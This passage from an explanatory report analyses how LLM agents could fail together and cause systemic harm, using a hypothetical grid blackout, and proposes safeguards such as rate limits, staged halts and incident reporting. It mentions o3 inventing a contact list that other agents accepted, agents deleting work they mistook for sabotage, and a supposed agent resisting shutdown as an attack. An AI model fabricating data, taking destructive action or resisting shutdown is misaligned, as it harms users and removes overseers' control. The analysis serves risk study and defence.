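In most of the experiments, the agents lost points, time or simulated money when coordination failed. Systemic harm spreads beyond the agents involved and impairs a service that many people depend on. Five tests help separate failures that could become systemic from those likely to stay small.

### Five tests

A failure is more likely to become systemic when the agents err in the same direction. Suppose 10,000 agents each estimate how much computing capacity they need, and each is typically 20% too high or too low. If their errors are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the total is typically off by only 0.2%. But if the errors of every pair of agents have a correlation of 0.25, the total is typically off by 10%, and adding more agents hardly helps. In their 2025 guide, Reid and colleagues call the extreme case monoculture collapse, in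 which agents built on similar models all fail on the same inputs.

A failure is more likely to grow into systemic harm if one error leads to others. Suppose each error causes m further errors on average. If m is below 1, a single error leads on average to 1/(1 − m) errors in total, counting itself, which is two if m is 0.5 and ten if m is 0.9. If m is above 1, errors can keep multiplying until something stops them.

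A failure is more likely to cause systemic harm if it grows faster than people can respond. If staff need ten minutes to notice a problem and act, a problem that doubles every minute will be about 1,000 times larger by then, while one that doubles every day will have grown by about half a percent.

A failure could grow into systemic harm if it reaches an essential service. People who dislike a computer game built by agents can play another, but they have no quick substitute for electricity, payments or an ambulance.

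Whether a failure grows into systemic harm depends partly on whether it can be undone. After the 2010 flash crash, the exchanges and the industry's regulator cancelled more than 20,000 trades. Most organisations can't cancel deals this way. Reid and colleagues point out that once an agent has committed its owner to a deal with another organisation, the owner can't reverse it alone. The owner has to negotiate or go to court, and the other side may already have shipped the goods.

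A failure can become large without passing all five tests. In Wang and Zhang's vote, the models didn't influence each other's answers, but the wording moved most of them in the same direction. If agents' errors don't lean in the same direction or spread from one agent to another, the harm will probably stay small unless one agent controls something important, which would be a single-agent risk rather than a coordination failure.

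### The tests applied to six failures

In the table, "shown" means LLM agents have done this in an experiment or in use, even if only in a game. "Plausible" means there is a known way for it to happen, or other software has done it. "Unsupported" means there is little evidence or argument for it so far.

| Failure | Same direction | One error leads to another | Outruns people | Reaches something essential | Hard to undo |
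|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong beliefs | Shown | Shown | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible |
| Overthinking | Shown | Plausible | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Framing | Shown | Unsupported | Plausible | Plausible | Unsupported |
| Disclosure | Shown | Shown | Plausible | Plausible | Unsupported |
| Identical behaviour | Shown | Shown | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible |
| Mistaken hostility | Shown | Shown | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible |

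All six failures can lead agents to err in the same way, though agents running different models don't always share the same errors. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro avoided most of the mistakes other models made about what a partner knew.

The evidence that wrong beliefs can reinforce themselves comes mainly from Das and Dube's model, whose defections provoked retaliation that made its opponent harder to recognise. That was one model playing against a fixed program, so it doesn't show that the same loop could spread through a large group. Overthinking could spread if one agent reasons its way to free-riding and others stop contributing in response. Framing is rated "unsupported" because the models in the main experiments answered separately. That rating could change if agents passed the wording on in their messages.

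The experiments didn't test whether operators could stop a failure in time if they tried, so no failure has been shown to be too fast for people to stop. The flooded job queue is the clearest sign that one might be. Overthinking gives people more time to react, because long reasoning slows an agent down.

Whether a failure disrupts an essential service depends more on where organisations deploy their agents than on what caused the failure. The closest case so far came from vehicles behaving identically, when stalled robotaxis delayed an ambulance, but those cars were not LLM agents.

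Failures caused by framing or disclosure should be the easiest to reverse, because an operator can correct a prompt or restart the agents without the information that misled them. Wrong beliefs can cause permanent losses. A fund that sells assets at a discount during a needless run doesn't recover the difference, and agents that mistake one another for saboteurs may delete work that has no backup.

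### A worked example on the electricity grid

Some software already bids in electricity markets without human approval. Reid and colleagues mention Tesla's Autobidder, which trades for a large battery in South Australia. During an electricity shortage, many small, sensible decisions could in principle combine to cause a blackout.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI agents control a car charger and a battery in each of 400,000 homes, and that the two devices together can draw 5 kilowatts per home. On a winter evening, a fault shuts down a power station that supplies 600 megawatts. The grid operator has 1,500 megawatts in reserve and warns of possible shortages later that night.

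| What happens | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Agents in 120,000 homes start charging before the shortage arrives, which adds 600 megawatts of demand | Many agents read the same warning and respond by stocking up |
| Prices rise, and agents in another 80,000 homes start charging, which adds 400 megawatts | Agents treat a rising price as a sign of worse to come |
| The total shortfall reaches 1,600 megawatts and exceeds the reserve | The operator can't find more supply or limit the chargers in time |
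| Protective equipment cuts off several districts | Nothing else can reduce demand quickly enough |
| Power returns, all the batteries in those districts start charging at once, and the supply fails again | The agents don't wait for a random time or for permission |
| Water pumps, phone masts and clinics stop working | The cuts last longer than their backup power |

The first step is plausible. *LLM-Mediated Demand Response Coordination in Smart Microgrids* (2026) compares the choice to cut electricity use to a public goods game, since a home that cuts its use bears the inconvenience while everyone on the grid benefits. A home that charges early gains the convenience, while everyone on the grid bears the harm.

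The second step is the weakest, because a high price normally reduces demand. An agent told to keep the bill low would stop charging its battery, or even sell power from it. In *MARLEM* (2026), a simulation of a local energy market, batteries steadied the balance between supply and demand even when simple rules controlled them. However, the simulated homes were designed to have complementary needs, with some generating power in the morning and others using it in the evening. After an outage, most homes may need power at the same time.

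*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes how a price rise in an electricity market could attract more buyers. A favourable forecast leads some trading bots to buy, the rising price attracts bots that follow trends, and news reports about the rise bring in still more buyers, creating a bubble and then a crash. This loop requires bots that can interpret news in real time and place orders without approval. A blackout could follow only if the trades also changed how much power people use or produce, but the danger is greater than in an ordinary market because all the power flows through one connected network.

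LLM agents have also pushed up prices in simulated electricity auctions. In *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (2026), homes traded power with each other. When LLMs did all the bidding, sellers gradually raised prices above the equilibrium by exploiting what buyers would have to pay elsewhere. The higher prices cost buyers money, but this result doesn't show that the agents would stock up during a shortage.

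If each of the six steps had a 50% chance of happening once the previous ones had, about one such fault in 64 would lead to the whole sequence. But several of the conditions, such as the size of the reserve, are lasting features of a grid. Some grids might therefore fail after most faults of this kind and others after none, so an average probability would be a poor guide for any one operator.

### The case for concern

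The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which summarizes work by Hammond and colleagues, lists network effects among seven factors that make failures more likely. Network effects occur when a small change in how agents are connected greatly changes what the group does. Suppose each agent has a 10% chance of passing an error to each agent it messages. With nine contacts, an agent passes the error to 0.9 others on average (m = 0.9), and one error leads to about ten in total. With eleven, m is 1.1, and an error that takes hold could reach nearly a fifth of a large population.

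Experiments have not yet found such a sharp change among LLM agents. In Ilami and Heydari's experiment, rearranging the links between the ten agents had at most a moderate effect, though ten agents may be too few to reveal a tipping point. The foundation says that most of the dynamics it describes "have not yet emerged".

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment backed by more than 30 countries, warns that errors can spread between agents and that agents built on the same model or tools may fail together. It adds that no combination of current methods makes AI systems as reliable as critical uses require. But it says that evidence of such failures in deployed systems "remains limited". Experiments published since then have mostly added evidence from test environments.

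In an August 2026 report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues describe how trouble could start in an ordinary consumer market. In their example, one electricity retailer cuts its price slightly, and a large number of shopping agents switch their owners to it. The retailer raises its price to cope with the demand, so the agents all move to the next-cheapest company, which then does the same. They argue that agents could bring the kind of rapid feedback seen in flash crashes and bank runs to markets that have never had it.

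That argument depends on large numbers of agents acting without asking permission, and such agents are not yet common. The companies Reid and colleagues consulted rarely connected agents to one another on purpose, but their agents could still interact by accident through shared documents, calendars and code.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, one of whom feared that interacting agents would cause cascading failures faster than people could intervene. Another thought that proper controls could prevent agents from coordinating cyberattacks. Neither comment shows how likely such failures are.

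### The case against

Past flash events mostly reversed within minutes or hours. This is good evidence that fast failures needn't cause lasting damage, but prices are unusually easy to restore. The companies whose shares fell in the 2010 flash crash were worth about as much afterwards as before, so buyers had a reason to return. When a district loses power in winter, restoring it doesn't undo the harm to residents who spent hours without heating.

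Agents in real use also have different models, instructions and information, which should make their errors less alike. But the models may differ less than they appear to. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time.

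A group of different models can also spread one model's mistake. In the AI Village, a public experiment with agents from several companies, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked another agent to look up the list, that agent created an empty file with a matching name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, even though people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. The cascade started with one agent's error, so it wasn't a pure coordination failure, but it shows that different models don't always correct each other.

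Newer models coordinate better on several tests. Mythos 5's agents nearly always reached a truce over the programming language, and pairs running GPT-5.5 came close to matching a single agent on CooperBench. If this continues, misunderstandings should become rarer. But better models don't add room to a road, and agents running the recent GPT-6 Luna still crowded onto the same one when given a tip. Organisations may also give better models more important work, so that failures become less frequent but more harmful.

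Operators can usually switch agents off if they own all of them. But Reid and colleagues say no single operator can stop a failure that spreads through marketplaces and online services with many owners, and an operator that halted other companies' business might have no legal protection. Stopping can also cause harm, as it did when Waymo's cars stalled.

### From a disruption to a catastrophe

The blackout in the worked example would be a serious disruption. It could kill people who depend on medical equipment, but engineers would probably restore power within hours or days. A catastrophe would kill very large numbers of people or shut down essential services for months.

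For a blackout to grow into systemic harm, several other things would have to go wrong. The failure would have to destroy equipment that takes months to replace, or recur whenever engineers restarted the grid. The systems that normally help people through a blackout, such as phone networks, fuel deliveries and payments, would have to fail at the same time. People would also have to be unable to run the grid by hand, perhaps because the agents had replaced both the manual controls and the staff who knew how to use them.

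These depend mostly on how people design and staff essential services, so people can prevent them. None follows from the coordination failure itself. No experiment or past event has shown well-meaning AI agents causing harm on that scale.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats loss of control as a separate risk, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can regain it only at extreme cost or not at all. The agents in the blackout would still be under control, because they would stop charging if their owners told them to. Mistaken hostility is the coordination failure most likely to lead to loss of control. An agent that mistakes other agents' changes for sabotage might also mistake a shutdown order for an attack and resist it, although nobody has shown this.

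### Safeguards for the whole system

A rate limit protects a shared service even if no one knows why the agents might fail. In the forty-clinic example, the laboratory's server could answer 200 requests a minute. If each clinic could send at most five a minute, the total could not exceed 200, whatever the agents believed and however their instructions were worded. The limit would have to apply before requests reached the server, because refusing them also used up its capacity. It would also have to cover any programs the agents wrote.

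Voluntary limits are unlikely to last. Reid and colleagues argue that an organisation whose agents hold back will lose out to others whose agents don't, so whoever runs the shared service needs to enforce the limit. But under a fixed limit, a clinic with an urgent case would have to wait even when the server was idle, unless the laboratory kept some capacity for emergencies.

Reid and colleagues also suggest a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and its action, to slow feedback and give people time to respond. A delay could backfire if agents can't cancel during it. Shopping agents that all chose the same retailer an hour earlier would still buy from it at the same time, even if its price had since gone up. A delay would probably work better if agents could see how many others had made the same choice and cancel, although many of them might then cancel at once.

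Automatic halts can work in stages, first slowing the agents down and then stopping them if the problem grows. Reid and colleagues recommend keeping the exact trigger secret so that agents can't exploit it. Secrecy might also prevent a rush to act just before a halt, but it makes planning harder for honest users. A halt must reach every agent, since stopping a supervising agent may leave its helpers running. It must also leave the systems they control in a safe state. A car charger can switch off, but a heating system in winter can't stay off for long.

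Developers still do little testing of agents in groups. Anderson reviewed system cards, the documents AI companies publish about the abilities and risks of new models, and as of August 2026 found only some basic group tests for Claude Opus 5 and a simulated business competition called Vending Bench Arena. Single-agent tests would miss most of the failures in the table. Testing small groups may not be enough either, because Flint and colleagues found that outcomes can change between ten agents and a thousand.

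No company can fully test how its agents will behave with other companies' agents, because it can't see how those agents work. Reid and colleagues propose joint trials in a shared test environment. A company could instead build stand-ins for the other agents, but the results would depend on its guesses about them. Any test also goes out of date as the mix of agents changes. A booking agent that works well alongside a handful of rivals may fail six months later, when dozens compete for the same places. Reid and colleagues' 2025 guide therefore recommends starting in simulation and then exposing the agents to real consequences in stages.

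Shared incident reports would reveal patterns that no single owner can see. Each clinic in the example would notice only a slow server, while a combined record would show that all forty clinics had started asking more often at the same moment. The reports would need to include near misses, exact times and the models involved. Companies may be reluctant to share these details, so Reid and colleagues suggest making reports a condition of using a shared platform.

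### Who is responsible when agents have different owners

Investigators can fail to assign responsibility because the records are incomplete, because the decisive mistake is hard to find in them, or because there was no decisive mistake. Better records help with the first two problems. They wouldn't identify a culprit in the blackout example, where each of the 200,000 homes added only 5 kilowatts for an understandable reason.

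Reid and colleagues give a simpler case in which a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent exchange a correct record of a coffee order, with a quantity of 18 and a delivery date of 03-07-2026. The buyer's agent means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's agent reads it as 18 crates on 3 July. Each company could sign its log to show that nobody had altered it, and the two logs would match. Only an earlier agreement on what the fields meant could settle who should pay.

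*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that no single actor can make AI agents reliable. Its ten principles for managing agents include stability among groups of agents and the ability to interrupt them, but it says that managing such groups still needs research. However, if several parties share responsibility without dividing it, each can assume that another will act.

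A workable division would give each duty to whoever can carry it out. An agent's owner would be responsible for its instructions and for whether it obeys limits and orders to stop. The operator of a shared service would set those limits and monitor total demand, which no owner can see. Developers would test for tendencies that all copies of a model share. In the blackout example, the grid operator would need the legal power to pause car chargers, and the companies that supplied the agents would have to make sure the chargers responded.

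Contracts can set this out for a marketplace or a group of business partners. But on the open internet, many agents have no verifiable owner, and no operator has the authority to impose a limit on them all. Reid and colleagues compare the problem to website security, which improved greatly after a free service called Let's Encrypt began issuing the certificates that browsers use to check a site's identity. No equivalent yet exists for AI agents.
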